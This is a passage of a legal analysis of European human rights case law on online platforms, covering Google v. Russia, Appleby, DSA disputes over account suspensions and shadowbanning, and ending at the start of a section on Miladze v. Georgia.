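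Under that formula, the total penalty after *n* weeks is 700,000 × (2ⁿ − 1) roubles. It comes to 10.5 million after four weeks, 716 million after ten and 734 billion after twenty. Google said Tsargrad had earned an average of 24,400 roubles a day from advertising before the suspension, so ten weeks of penalties equalled about 80 years of that income. Twenty weeks would have cost Google five times the combined revenue that the justice of the peace used to calculate the first large fine.

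An appeal court capped the penalty at 1 billion roubles until September 2022, after which it would again have no limit. Google restored the accounts the day after it learned of this ruling, but did not let Tsargrad earn advertising revenue from them. In March 2022 a bailiff seized about 4.6 billion roubles from Google Russia and appointed an expert, who took one day to conclude that Google had not fully complied. Google had no chance to comment. The next day the bailiff transferred 1 billion roubles to Tsargrad, which announced it would spend the money supporting the invasion of Ukraine.

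More than twenty other claimants, mostly state-owned or state-affiliated television channels, brought similar claims, and nearly all of them won. Google Russia filed for bankruptcy in June 2022. Google calculated that the penalties exceeded 16 trillion US dollars by September.

### What rights a platform has

Other people had made the videos, so the Court had to explain why any of this limited Google's freedom of expression. On the take-down requests, it relied on an earlier case about a Turkish broadcaster and held that forcing a platform operator to restrict content under threat of a penalty is in principle an interference. The fines pressured Google to censor YouTube and so interfered with "its role as a provider of a platform" for the exchange of ideas.

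Recognising the platform's own right to free expression is practical, because the platform receives the fine and is often the only party able to challenge it. The person who made a video may not know about the request, or may be in prison. The Court had said in Tamiz v. the United Kingdom (2017) that Google and its users both have rights under Article 10, but that case concerned private life under Article 8 and involved Google only indirectly. McGonagle (2025), in *Violation of Big Tech's free speech rights by Russia*, describes the judgment as the latest contribution to an emerging theme in the case law, online platforms' own right to free expression.

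The Court went further on Tsargrad. It has long held that Article 10 includes a right to stay silent, and that a state interferes with free expression when it compels someone to publish a particular statement. The Court applied this principle to hosting, finding that the Russian courts had overridden Google's "right to determine what content it was prepared to host on its platform" and that the commercial setting did not remove Google's protection.

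The comparison with compelled statements is not very close. Few viewers would assume that Google agrees with a television channel because the channel has a YouTube account. Google also said it had suspended Tsargrad because of US sanctions. Kazuaki Shimazaki, commenting on De Naeyer's article, objected that Google had told the Russian courts that the sanctions required the suspension and then told the European Court that it was a free choice. The Court did not discuss this difficulty. It could usefully have answered that a company is entitled to resist a compelled publication even if its reasons for refusing are legal or commercial.

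Judge Darian Pavli, who presided over the Chamber, agreed that Russia had violated Article 10 but criticised the reasoning in a concurring opinion. He called the finding about Google's "role" as a platform novel and noted that the majority had not elaborated on it. If a platform is not a traditional publisher or distributor, he asked, "what exactly are they?" The answer affects how much protection a platform should have. YouTube does some things that resemble an editor choosing a front page, which is plainly expression, and others that resemble a telephone company disconnecting a customer, which usually is not.

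### Why Russia failed the necessity test

The Court did not decide whether the Russian law behind the take-down fines was clear enough. It doubted that Russia had pursued a legitimate aim, because it could not see how political opinions and independent reporting threatened national security. It still considered whether the fines were necessary.

The content Google had refused to remove included support for an imprisoned politician, calls for peaceful demonstrations and news about a war. The Court found no hate speech or incitement to violence in any of it. Russian law required the information to be untrue and to create a specific risk, but the Russian courts had not checked either point or asked how many people had seen the videos. They had assumed that anything contradicting the official account was dangerous. The Court added that the fines were likely to deter Google from hosting criticism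 of the authorities.

The Court considered the calls to demonstrate only under Article 10, although they would have mattered to anyone trying to organise a protest. Google had not complained under Article 11 and would have been an unlikely applicant in a case about peaceful assembly.

The Court considered the content and the fines together, so it is hard to tell how it would judge a large fine for refusing to remove unlawful content. Shimazaki argues that the judgment leaves states with little power over large platforms, because a company like Google can treat small fines as a business expense. The early fines support his argument, since they did not change Google's behaviour. De Naeyer's reply seems the better reading of the judgment: Russia was trying to silence legitimate dissent, which is different from enforcing a proper take-down law. The EU's Digital Services Act allows fines of up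 to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, a higher ceiling than the 5% of Russian revenue in Google's first large fine. The Court objected to the size of Google's fines in a case where there was no good reason for any fine, and did not suggest that fines based on turnover are always excessive.

In the Tsargrad part of the case, the Court had "serious doubts" about the legal basis but accepted, for the sake of argument, that Russia wanted to protect the channel's rights as a user. It noted that Russia was defending the public's right to receive information from Tsargrad while demanding that Google remove independent news about Ukraine. It found the penalties "grossly disproportionate" and the enforcement in bad faith. The original order had required Google to restore access and had not mentioned advertising revenue, but the bailiff kept collecting money on that basis.

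Pavli thought the majority had relied on the wrong reasons. He wrote that a government's hypocrisy is not enough to dismiss a private company's claim under ordinary civil law. He also thought the majority's focus on the size of the penalties risked suggesting that Russia could have forced Google to host Tsargrad with a reasonable penalty. He would have found a violation mainly because the Russian courts never seriously considered the Article 10 rights of Google or Tsargrad. He had little doubt that a platform can restrict the account of someone who sponsors a separatist war.

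Pavli's approach would have been more useful to other courts. For example, a national court might order a platform to restore an opposition candidate's account during an election campaign, with a penalty of 1,000 euros a day. The order interferes with the platform's right to choose what it hosts, but the penalty is modest and the government is not censoring anyone. The majority's reasoning is almost no help in such a case. Under Pavli's approach, the national court would at least know to weigh the candidate's freedom of expression against the platform's and explain the result.

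De Naeyer also points out that some of the Moscow court's arguments were reasonable. EU law, too, requires platforms to give notice before they terminate a business user's account. The Strasbourg Court did not address the missing notice or the six-year delay. It said that the original order had not covered advertising revenue, but did not consider how important that revenue is to a news outlet on YouTube.

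### The duty of care in paragraph 79

In its reasoning on the take-down fines, the Court said of platforms in general that when intermediaries manage content or play a curatorial or editorial role, "including through the use of algorithms", their influence on public debate creates "duties of care and due diligence". These duties may increase "in proportion to the reach of the relevant expressive activity". Running a recommender system plainly counts as managing or curating content through algorithms.

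Much of the Court's wording comes from point 1.3.9 of the Council of Europe recommendation, which also refers to intermediaries that manage content or play a curatorial or editorial role, "including through the use of algorithms". But the Committee of Ministers addressed that point to governments, telling them to take a "graduated and differentiated" approach and set the right levels of protection and responsibility for each kind of intermediary, while protecting pluralism. The Court wrote instead that the duties arise from what the platform does. It also added "care" and "due diligence", and the idea that the duties may grow with the platform's reach.

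An earlier version of the recommendation is closer to the Court's wording. The Council of Europe's 2017 draft, *Recommendation CM/Rec(2017x)xx*, states that an intermediary's duty of care rises with its market dominance and its importance to public discourse. The Committee of Ministers left that sentence out of the preamble it adopted. The Court did not cite the draft, but it did cite the Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on very large platforms and is a more likely influence.

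"Reach" could mean the size of the platform, on which the EU's extra duties depend, or the audience of a particular post or video. The Court referred to the reach of the "expressive activity", which more naturally means the audience. On that reading, YouTube would have to take more care over a video with ten million views than over one with ten. This would be a sensible way to direct limited attention, just as Delfi's editors could have started with the busiest discussions. It would also mean that a platform increases its own duties whenever its algorithm recommends a video widely. The Court considered a related question from the speaker's side in Miladze v. Georgia, where an algorithm had spread the applicant's video.

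The statement in paragraph 79 did not affect the result and is therefore an *obiter dictum*, like the remark about automatic filtering in Sanchez. The Court began the next paragraph with "In the present case, however" and found for Google without identifying any duty that Google had breached or fulfilled. Its list of reasons for the violation does not mention the duties. Nobody had given the Court evidence about how YouTube ranks videos, and one paragraph earlier it had described the site as "primarily" a technological platform for storing and sharing what users upload.

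The Court also left out most of what a platform would need to know to comply. It did not say whether a platform owes these duties to people harmed by a post, to users whose posts it removes, or to the public. A platform that demotes a doubtful video might protect people the video could harm at the expense of the user who posted it.

The duties are easier to understand in the context of Article 10, which states that the exercise of free expression "carries with it duties and responsibilities". The Court uses that phrase when deciding how far a state can restrict someone who claims the freedom. Nobody can bring a case against YouTube in Strasbourg for lack of due diligence. But if YouTube complains about a new law on recommender systems, the government can cite paragraph 79 to argue that a company that shapes public debate must accept more regulation than one that only stores files.

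Two paragraphs later, the Court condemned Russia for compelling platforms to "act as censors of political speech on behalf of the State authorities". Pavli reconciles the two passages by arguing that a state may, in principle, require large platforms to take reasonable precautions against the mass distribution of harmful content, especially around elections, but must not make them suppress speech that the Convention clearly protects.

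The distinction between a duty of care and censorship works well for the easy cases. A law requiring YouTube to study whether its recommendations spread false information about polling stations, and to publish the findings, would impose a duty of care without requiring anyone to delete anything. Russia's demand to block Navalny's channel is censorship.

It is harder to classify a law that fines a platform whenever its algorithm shows "harmful disinformation" to more than a million people. The government never sends a take-down request, but the platform has to guess which posts a regulator will later call harmful, and its safest course is to demote anything doubtful before it becomes popular. Political posts would probably be demoted most because regulators are likely to disagree about them. Such a law could have much the same effect as Russia's, with less evidence of what the government wanted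 removed. The Court has not yet considered one. Consistently with both paragraphs, it could examine the incentives a duty creates as well as its stated purpose, and be more suspicious of duties that depend more on judging what people say.

### Could platforms use the judgment against regulation?

Muraca (2026), in *Recommender systems, platform power and the case Google LLC and others*, fears that Google, X or Meta could cite the judgment to defend removals, account suspensions and "shadowbanning" (demoting a user's posts without saying so) as exercises of their own freedom of expression, and then defend the design of their recommender systems in the same way. The judgment protected Google against an authoritarian government, but in a democracy the platform may be the more powerful party. Muraca accepts that the judgment is not about recommender systems, and wants courts to read it together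 with Pavli's opinion.

The best reply is that a state can still justify interfering with a platform's right to choose what to host. Russia lost because its penalties were enormous, it acted in bad faith and its concern for free speech was inconsistent. A court should not find any of these problems in an ordinary law on recommender systems. The EU's rules, for example, require platforms to explain the main criteria their systems use, and the largest platforms to offer a version that does not rely on profiling the user. Neither rule forces a platform to carry a particular speaker, unlike the order about Tsargrad.

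Paragraph 79 would also create a problem for a platform that relied on this argument. The more the platform presents its ranking as an editorial activity, the more clearly it falls among the intermediaries that have duties of care. The EU's Court of Justice created a similar problem for platforms with its June 2026 ruling on algorithms and the hosting exemption.

Companies will probably test these limits first at the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Dommering (2026), a Dutch scholar of information law, notes in a commentary on the judgment that the Digital Services Act makes very large platforms responsible for countering disinformation and backs this with high fines. Dommering expects the court to decide, in line with the Strasbourg case law, whether the Act is compatible with fundamental rights. The judgment against Russia could therefore influence the regulation of recommender systems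 even if no such case reaches Strasbourg.

Muraca's concern remains partly valid. Before the judgment, a government could have argued that an order to restore a user's account did not affect the platform's freedom of expression. Now it has to justify the order against opponents who can afford extensive litigation. Rules that require platforms to carry certain content, such as election broadcasts or posts by recognised news outlets, are the most open to challenge. They may well be justifiable, but the majority said so little about what would justify them that a cautious legislature might not adopt them.

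### Twitter and Meta

In January 2026 the European Court of Human Rights applied the judgment to two other American companies in *Case of Gritsevich and Others v. Russia*. A Committee decided 24 applications together. Most came from individuals whom Russia had punished for what they had said or posted, but one was from Twitter and another from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Russian courts had fined Twitter 27.9 million roubles and Meta 70 million for failing to remove posts about protests in support of Navalny. Doughty Street Chambers, where some of the companies' lawyers practise, says in its note *Russia’s measures to restrict access to social media platforms violate Article 10* that both companies had refused to block the content.

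The Committee found violations of Article 10 in a few lines, saying it saw no reason to depart from earlier cases. For Twitter and Meta, it cited only the part of the Google judgment about take-down requests. It therefore treated that part as settled law less than seven months after the Chamber's judgment, but added no support for the more controversial part about compelled hosting. The cited passage includes paragraph 79, but the Committee did not discuss any duty of care.

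Google's first turnover-based fine was about 100 times Meta's total and 260 times Twitter's. In brief reasoning, the Committee still described the smaller penalties as excessive, and it also cited the suppression of political speech. A government therefore can't distinguish the Google judgment just because its own fines are in the millions rather than the billions, at least if the posts are political and its courts have not properly examined them.

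Roskomnadzor's requests also went beyond the web addresses that the Prosecutor General's Office had authorised in its decisions. The Committee recorded this without analysing it. In a case against another state, this could be a separate reason for finding a violation, since an agency that exceeds its authorisation may have no legal basis for its request.

### A judgment without a defence

Russia, by then no longer a party to the Convention, submitted no arguments in the Google case. The Court held that it could still decide the case. The judgment has the same formal status as any other Chamber judgment and became final in October 2025.

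The judgment is nevertheless a weaker precedent on the points that another government would have contested. No one argued that a host has no expression of its own to protect, or that YouTube's algorithms should reduce its protection. The Court used Google's figure for Tsargrad's advertising income. Russia was also unlikely to ask for a referral to the Grand Chamber, which might have clarified the reasoning. Pavli thought it "unfortunate" that the government had not defended a law supposedly meant to prevent mass disinformation. Gritsevich adds little independent support, because all three judges on the Committee had sat in the Google case.

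Russia's absence does little to weaken the core finding, because the Russian courts' judgments showed that they had not considered whether the videos were untrue or dangerous, and better advocacy could not have changed that. Paragraph 79 and the right to choose what to host are more vulnerable, because a future Chamber that hears full argument from a democratic government could reasonably narrow either one.

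The judgment has had little effect in Russia. The Council of Europe (2025) reminded the Russian government in December that it must still carry out the Court's judgments. But Memorial, a Russian human rights organisation, reports that the laws remain in force and that a court fined Google another 3.8 million roubles under the same article in July 2025, the month of the judgment. Memorial puts the penalties over Tsargrad and other pro-government channels at 91.5 quintillion roubles.

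De Naeyer argues that the Court should have used such an easy case to set standards for harder ones, including users' procedural rights when a platform removes their posts or suspends their accounts. Pavli also wanted the Court to start addressing users' access to platforms, and thought it would have to revisit its 2003 judgment in Appleby v. the United Kingdom. But Tsargrad, the only user whose account was in dispute, was not a party, and the government that had taken its side did not appear, so the Court would have been making rules about users after hearing only from Google.

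## Appleby v. the United Kingdom: is there a right to a private forum?

Suppose a campaigner with 12,000 followers on a social network posts a photograph of a burnt-out bus and condemns the people who set fire to it. The network's classifier mistakes the post for praise of the attack. The company's software deletes the post, suspends the campaigner's account, and rejects an appeal two minutes later. The post is lawful, and no public authority asked the company to act. In three weeks the local council will vote on closing a night bus route that the campaigner wants to save.

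Google could complain in Strasbourg because Russia had fined it. The campaigner has no state act to complain about, and would have to argue that the state had a positive obligation to protect their freedom of expression against the company. The leading judgment on that argument is Appleby v. the United Kingdom, which concerned a shopping centre.

### The stand at the Galleries

The town centre of Washington, in north-east England, is called the Galleries. A public development corporation built it and sold it to a private company, Postel, in 1987. By 1998 Postel owned a shopping mall there with walkways and about 3,000 parking spaces. The public library, the health centre and the police station were in or near it.

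In March 1998 Eileen Appleby set up two stands at the entrance to the Galleries to collect signatures against a plan to build a college on the only playing field near the town centre. Postel's security guards stopped her. When her group asked for permission, the manager replied that the owner was strictly neutral on political and religious issues. The mall had admitted the Salvation Army, school choirs and British Gas, and in 2001 it let the local council consult residents there about how the council should be led.

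In *Appleby and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2003), a Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held by six votes to one that there had been no violation of Article 10 or Article 11. It did not hold the state directly responsible for the actions of Postel, the centre's owner, even though a public body had built the centre and a minister had approved the sale. The remaining question was whether the state had a positive obligation to protect the campaigners' freedom of expression, which the Court had to weigh against the owner's property rights.

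The Court held that Article 10 does not "bestow any freedom of forum". People do not automatically have a right to enter private property, or even all public property, to speak there. But the Court did not rule out a positive obligation on the state where a ban on access prevents "any effective exercise of freedom of expression" or destroys the essence of the right. Its example was a town controlled entirely by a private body, as in Marsh v. Alabama (1946), where the US Supreme Court applied free speech rights in a company-owned town.

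The Washington campaigners fell far outside that exception. They could hand out leaflets on the public paths leading to the Galleries, knock on doors, use the old town centre or approach the local press, and a hypermarket manager had once let them put a stand inside the store. About 3,200 people had sent letters in support. The campaigners said that the Galleries was the easiest and most effective place to reach people, but the Court considered it speculation that more would have written if the stand had stayed.

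The Court rejected the Article 11 complaint for the same reasons. The same test would therefore probably apply when a platform removes a group or an event page.

Judge Rait Maruste dissented. He thought that public authorities could not shed all responsibility for a town centre by privatising it, and that an owner's right to eject people without giving reasons no longer suited modern conditions. The second argument applies rather well to the suspended campaigner's case, but the first is of little use against a social network, which no government built or sold.

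### Counting the alternatives

National courts have applied Appleby to platforms. In 2021 YouTube removed two videos of speeches by the leader of Forum voor Democratie, a Dutch political party, and barred the party from uploading for seven days. One of the speeches was from a parliamentary debate. Both videos broke YouTube's rules on COVID-19 misinformation, for example by promoting the drug ivermectin. According to *Judgment on removal of political party's video and 7-day YouTube ban* (Ó Fathaigh, 2021), the Amsterdam District Court accepted that access to YouTube was very important for spreading a message, but found that Google's property rights allowed it in principle to set its own rules and that it had no duty to carry political speech. The party could reach the public through its website, its app, Facebook, Twitter and Instagram.

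The suspended campaigner would probably lose on this reasoning too. They could open an account on another network, print leaflets or write to the local paper. None of these would restore access to their 12,000 followers before the vote, but in Appleby the Court asked whether people could still speak in a meaningful way, and did not guarantee them the best available audience.

This approach has a weakness when several companies behave alike. A court reviewing one suspension will find that the other networks are open, and another court can find the same when it reviews the next. Large platforms often ban similar things, and some share hashes of terrorist images, so one wrong label could lead to removals on several services. An applicant who lost accounts on all the main networks within a week would have a much better claim to the exception than one who lost a single account, but nobody can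 say how many lost accounts would be enough.

The evidence would also be better than it was in 1998, when nobody could know how many signatures Appleby would have collected at the mall. A platform records how many people saw each post before and after a restriction, so a user who obtains those figures could use them as evidence of a lost audience.

### A satellite dish and a national court

The applicants in *Appleby* had no English judgment to complain about, because English law generally let owners eject people without justifying it. Anyone who brings a platform dispute to the Court will nearly always have a national judgment, because they must first use domestic remedies. That judgment can change the analysis, as it did in *Khurshid Mustafa and Tarzibachi v. Sweden* (2008).

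The applicants, a couple of Iraqi origin, rented a flat in a Stockholm suburb and used a satellite dish to watch television in Arabic and Farsi. A new landlord told them to remove it, citing a ban on outdoor aerials in the tenancy agreement. They took the dish down and put up another on an arm that extended through a small kitchen window. The landlord went to the rent review board, which sided with the family. The court of appeal then ruled for the landlord, writing that the family's freedom of information had no real importance for the case. The couple refused to give up the dish and had to move out with their three children after more than six years in the flat.

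Sweden argued that this was a private contract dispute. The Strasbourg Court answered that it cannot "remain passive" when a national court's interpretation of a private contract appears unreasonable, arbitrary, discriminatory or inconsistent with the principles of the Convention. The eviction resulted from the appeal court's ruling, so the ruling was an interference by a public authority. The Court unanimously found a violation of Article 10, because the appeal court had not properly weighed the right to receive information and because eviction was disproportionate.

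Part of the reasoning applies especially well to automated moderation. The landlord's main objection was that satellite dishes can fall on people, but an engineer had inspected this one and found it stable. The Swedish court nevertheless allowed the landlord to assess the risk generally, without considering each dish. The Strasbourg Court accepted that this might be convenient but gave it little weight against the family's interests. A platform also relies on a general assessment of risk when it suspends someone on a classifier's score and then refuses to look at the post. It can fairly argue that it has many more posts to assess than a landlord has dishes, but this argument is weaker once the user has appealed, because somebody then has to look at only one post.

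The campaigner should therefore sue the platform at home and rely on Article 10 expressly. If the national court rules that the terms of service allow the company to suspend anyone and that freedom of expression is irrelevant, the campaigner can cite the Swedish case. If the court carefully weighs both sides' interests and decides for the platform because other outlets were available, the complaint will probably fail under Appleby.

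The government would have some good replies even in the first situation. The Swedish family had no other way of watching those channels, and they lost their home. The Swedish court also ended the tenancy, whereas a court that dismisses the campaigner's claim only leaves the company's decision in place. This last difference should not be decisive, because the Court based its review on how the national judges interpreted the contract, and they interpret it whichever side wins. But the Court described the Swedish failure both as an interference and as a breach of a positive obligation, so which test applies remains arguable.

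### Pavli's case for revisiting Appleby

In his concurring opinion in *Google LLC and Others v. Russia* (2025), Judge Pavli argued that the *Appleby* principles no longer fit because large platforms, unlike a shopping mall, are "squarely in the information business", and because it has become much harder to decide whether a speaker has real alternatives.

The first reason supports both sides. Postel could ban all political campaigning and still run a shopping centre, while a social network would have little to offer without its users' speech. But newspapers are also in the information business, and they do not have to print every letter. The more a platform acts like an editor, the stronger its own claim to freedom of expression. Since Google v. Russia, it can also invoke a right to choose what it hosts, so the campaigner faces an opponent with more rights than Postel had in 2003.

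The argument about alternatives is better. The Court already examines alternatives closely when a state blocks a service, as it did in Cengiz and Boyarov. When a company excludes a user, the Court could likewise ask who the audience was and whether that audience could realistically follow the speaker elsewhere. This would not require a general right to an account, but the outcome would depend on the market, and a small forum would owe its users much less than YouTube would.

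A right of "unhindered access", which Pavli mentioned without endorsing, would go much further. A network that had to admit everybody would struggle to remove spammers and people who harass others, which would leave many users less free to speak. But Muraca cites a 2023 Human Rights Watch report that accused Meta of disproportionately restricting pro-Palestinian voices after the Hamas attack of 7 October, including people who had condemned Hamas. If a dominant network treats one side of a public debate this way, being able to post elsewhere is a poor remedy for the people on that side.

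Pavli's more modest proposal concerns procedure. He thought that, whatever the Court decides about access, states will have a strong enough interest in requiring large platforms to give users "basic due-process safeguards" against arbitrary exclusion. De Naeyer reads the opinion as a call for the Court itself to recognise that users are entitled to notice, reasons and an appeal, which goes further than Pavli's words require. If a state *may* impose such duties, it has a defence when a platform complains about them, but the campaigner needs the Court to hold that a state *must* impose them. Pavli left open what rights Article 10 itself gives users.

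The procedural approach avoids most of the conflict with the platform's own rights, because a company that has to explain a decision can still choose what to host. It works best for mistakes like the one about the bus. When software misreads a post, a reviewer who restores it is applying the company's own policy. The approach would have done little for Forum voor Democratie, whose videos did break YouTube's rules, because someone in that position objects to the rule itself and will not be satisfied by a clearer explanation of it.

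In July 2025, Pavli described the Court's case law on users' rights as limited and thought that a dispute between a platform and its users would most likely reach the Court eventually. Since then, there seem to have been no reports of a Strasbourg ruling or pending application about a suspension that a platform imposed purely on its own initiative. The Twitter and Meta judgment of January 2026 again concerned companies that a state had punished.

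### When a public authority is behind the removal

The campaigner's position would be much stronger if the police had asked for the suspension. In Kablis v. Russia, which concerned online calls to an unauthorised event, the authorities blocked the activist's social networking account. *Prior restraint of campaigning for a peaceful but unauthorised demonstration* (Ó Fathaigh and Voorhoof, 2019) reports that the Court unanimously found a breach of Article 10. The state had to justify the block and failed to do so, and Kablis did not have to show that he had no other outlet or that the essence of his right had been destroyed.

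Many platform decisions are neither officially ordered nor purely private, because public authorities have requested them informally. A police officer may flag a post through the same form that other users use, or a minister may telephone the company and mention a bill that the company dislikes. According to the Council of Europe, any request by public authorities to block, filter or remove internet content must comply with Article 10. The Court has not yet said when an informal request makes the state responsible for a platform's decision, but its judgments suggest which factors it would consider.

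Pressure on the company would matter most. In Google v. Russia the threat of a penalty made the requests an interference, and a hint about future regulation could have the same effect as a fine if the company had reason to believe it. The Court would probably also consider how specific the request was. An official who names the campaigner's account is much more directly connected to the suspension than one who asks every platform to do more about terrorism. It would also matter whether the company decided for itself. If a moderator reviewed the flagged post and found that it broke the rules, the government could argue that the officer had only done what any user can do. That argument fails if the platform removes whatever the police flag, as software could easily do.

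General encouragement is the hardest kind of state involvement to classify. When a member of parliament brought a case over YouTube's COVID-19 policy, a national court noted that the policy followed the advice of health authorities and the European Commission's call for help against misinformation, and concluded that the company had not acted unreasonably. The official encouragement therefore helped the platform's defence. In Strasbourg the same facts might instead help the user, as evidence that the state had a part in the removal, although a public appeal without any threat or named target would probably be too remote from the removal to show this.

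Users often cannot find out which kind of case they have. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform must tell the user whether it acted on someone's notice, but it must identify the sender only where this is strictly necessary. If the platform receives a formal order, however, it must tell the user so. A police force that wants to conceal its involvement therefore has a reason to use the ordinary notice form instead of issuing an order.

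### What EU law gives the campaigner

If the campaigner lives in the EU, the Digital Services Act is much more useful than Appleby. Article 17 requires a hosting service to give a clear and specific statement of reasons when it removes or demotes content, stops payments or suspends an account because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The statement must include the facts the company relied on, the law or rule it applied, whether software detected the content or made the decision, and how the user can challenge the decision.

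Under Article 20, users of all but the smallest platforms have at least six months to complain to the company, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and the company cannot decide them solely by automated means. A rejection after two minutes would be hard to reconcile with this. The duty applies only to complaints, so the original removal may still be automated.

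Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified body outside the courts, but that body's decision is not binding. Gamepressure's *YouTuber loses channel to AI error, wins legal battle* reports that YouTube terminated a creator's channel in November 2024 for "spam and deceptive practices" and instantly rejected his appeal. The dispute body ADROIT decided in his favour in July 2025, finding that YouTube could not point to any violation, but YouTube did not restore the channel. The campaigner might also win and remain suspended.

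Only a court can make a binding decision, and national courts differ on how far human rights apply between a user and a company. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Special Collection of the Case Law on Freedom of Expression* (2024) surveys claims based on the idea that human rights also bind powerful companies, though to a lesser degree than states. The Higher Regional Court in Munich took a strong version of this view in January 2020, when it held that Facebook must not sanction comments that the German constitution protects. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a milder one in July 2021. It allowed Facebook to ban some lawful speech, but only if the company told users about removals and heard them before suspending their accounts. This position is quite close to what Pavli proposed four years later.

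### Mekić: a post about scanning that the scanner flagged

The campaigner learned of the suspension immediately, but a user may not notice when a platform demotes their posts. Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and PhD student who paid for an X Premium account, found out in October 2023 from other users, who told him they could no longer find him. His name no longer appeared in search suggestions, and X did not show his posts in search results or in the timelines of people who did not follow him.

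He had shared a news report about an EU plan to scan private chats for child sexual abuse. X's software for detecting posts associated with child sexual exploitation responded to the post by restricting his whole account. In January 2024 X told him that it had lifted the restriction and that the post had not broken its rules. X also said that its system had safeguards for journalists and researchers.

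Mekić brought his case without a lawyer under the European small claims procedure, which covers claims of up to 5,000 euros, and estimated his loss at $1.87. X argued that the case was worth far more because of its consequences for other disputes. The Amsterdam District Court (2024) held that only his own claim counted, since any small claim against a large company would otherwise be treated as a large one.

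The court ruled on 5 July 2024 that X had broken its contract. Mekić could still post, but he was not getting everything he had paid for. X relied on terms that let it suspend paid services at any time and for any reason, and the court found them unfair under EU consumer law. It accepted that preventing the spread of child abuse images is very important, but this post contained none, and the fact that an automated system had flagged it did not justify the restriction.

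X also lost on Article 17. It argued that it had restricted an account, not "specific information", the term used in the Act. The court answered that hiding an account also hides its posts, and that up to 64 million European users could see less of them. X could not excuse its vague messages by pointing to the number of posts it handles, because large platforms are held to a higher standard under the Act. Golunova (2024), in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*, reports that X had also failed to provide a proper contact point for users. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA’s first shadow banning case*, writes that, to the best of his knowledge, the decision is the first on shadow banning and the first to award damages under the Act.

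A separate case about Mekić's personal data took longer. X had given him only about 10% of the data it held, citing company secrets. On 14 April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered extensive access, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data* (2026). MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026) reports a penalty of 4,000 euros for each day of delay. The bus campaigner could use the same right of access to ask what label the classifier had attached to them, and perhaps to find out whether anyone had flagged the post.

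### Vandendriessche: demotion without a human decision

The Ghent Court of Appeal had ruled on a similar restriction a month before the Amsterdam court. In early 2021 Meta secretly reduced the reach of the Belgian politician Tom Vandendriessche's Facebook page, citing hate speech and other breaches of its rules. *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META* (Stolle, 2024) explains that the court held Vandendriessche could not rely on Article 10 directly against a company, but that Article 10 could influence the meaning of open standards in private law, such as the duty to perform a contract in good faith.

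The court relied mainly on data protection law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The court found that demotion had such an effect on a politician, who needs to reach voters, but that the deletion of individual posts did not. Exceptions exist, for instance where a company needs the automated decision to perform a contract, but the person must then be able to contest it. Vandendriessche could not contest the demotion, and Meta had not shown that any human had taken part in the decision.

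The court also found that Meta had acted in bad faith. It considered how long and severe the restriction was and noted that it did not apply to his paid advertising accounts, which gave the impression that Meta imposed only sanctions that cost it nothing. He had bought advertisements to reach his own followers, and Meta had to compensate him for those he bought in 2021.

He lost on two important points. First, the court found that Meta had read its own rules correctly for three of the four groups of deleted posts it examined. The exception was a post about a terrorist attack, which the court thought Meta should have left up because the rules did not cover posts that condemn violence. All the deletions were still unlawful, because Meta had not properly informed users about automated decisions. Second, he failed to prove that the demotion continued after 2021. His reach was still well below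 its 2020 level, but the court accepted Meta's argument that reach depends on many things, including a change Meta had made across the whole platform.

The ruling on the terrorist attack post would help the campaigner, whose photograph was also a condemnation. It is less certain that a court would treat a local activist's suspension as "similarly significant" under Article 22. An account with 12,000 followers and a council vote three weeks away would be good evidence that it was, but suspending someone who mostly posts holiday pictures might not qualify.

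The difficulty over proof is likely to recur, because users can see a deletion, but a fall in reach can have causes other than demotion, and the platform holds most of the data that could show the cause. The Strasbourg Court has not decided whether demotion limits freedom of expression. Demotion ordered by a state should count as a limit, because Article 10 protects the spreading of ideas, which demotion reduces. If a company demotes someone on its own initiative, Appleby is an even greater obstacle than in a suspension case, since the user can still post and some people will still see the posts.

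### Three weeks until the vote

None of these final judgments would have come in time for the campaigner. Mekić waited about nine months, and Vandendriessche more than three years. An interim order is far more useful, and the Ghent court had issued one against Meta earlier in Vandendriessche's case, with a penalty of 1,000 euros an hour. A Greek court granted a temporary injunction to a lawyer whose Facebook and Instagram accounts Meta had deactivated without notice, as Proto Thema's *Greek court orders Meta to reactivate user’s Facebook and Instagram accounts* (2025) reports.

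Meta could object that such an order overrides its right to choose what it hosts. The campaigner can fairly reply that Meta never chose to exclude posts condemning arson. A court that enforces Meta's published rules interferes much less with the company's freedom than the Russian courts interfered with Google's when they made it carry Tsargrad.

If the platform restores the account too late, the remaining remedy is damages, which tend to be modest. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Paris court ordered Meta in June 2024 to pay 4,000 euros to a historian whose account it had wrongly closed, to compensate her for the advertising she had bought to build an audience. The campaigner gained 12,000 followers without paying for advertising, and so would have no such spending to recover.

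### Outside the European Union

A campaigner in Appleby's town could not use the Digital Services Act, because the United Kingdom has left the EU. People in the other non-EU members of the Council of Europe also depend on national law and the Convention, so whether the Court develops Appleby matters much more to them than to people in the EU.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence may eventually help. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and enters into force after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. States bound by it must ensure that people can get enough information to contest decisions made with AI systems that significantly affect human rights, and that they can complain to a competent authority. A classifier that suspends political campaigners could well be such a system.

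But the treaty is weaker for private companies than for public authorities. Each state can choose whether to apply its obligations to companies directly or to deal with the risks through "other appropriate measures". The campaigner also could not complain to the Strasbourg Court under this treaty. They would still have to rely on Article 10, but could cite the treaty as evidence that European states now expect people to be able to challenge an automated decision.

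## Miladze v. Georgia: a video spread by a recommendation algorithm

Irakli Miladze posted a video on TikTok in December 2022 that received more than 100,000 views. In *Case of Miladze v. Georgia* (2026), a Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights counted the size of that audience against him.

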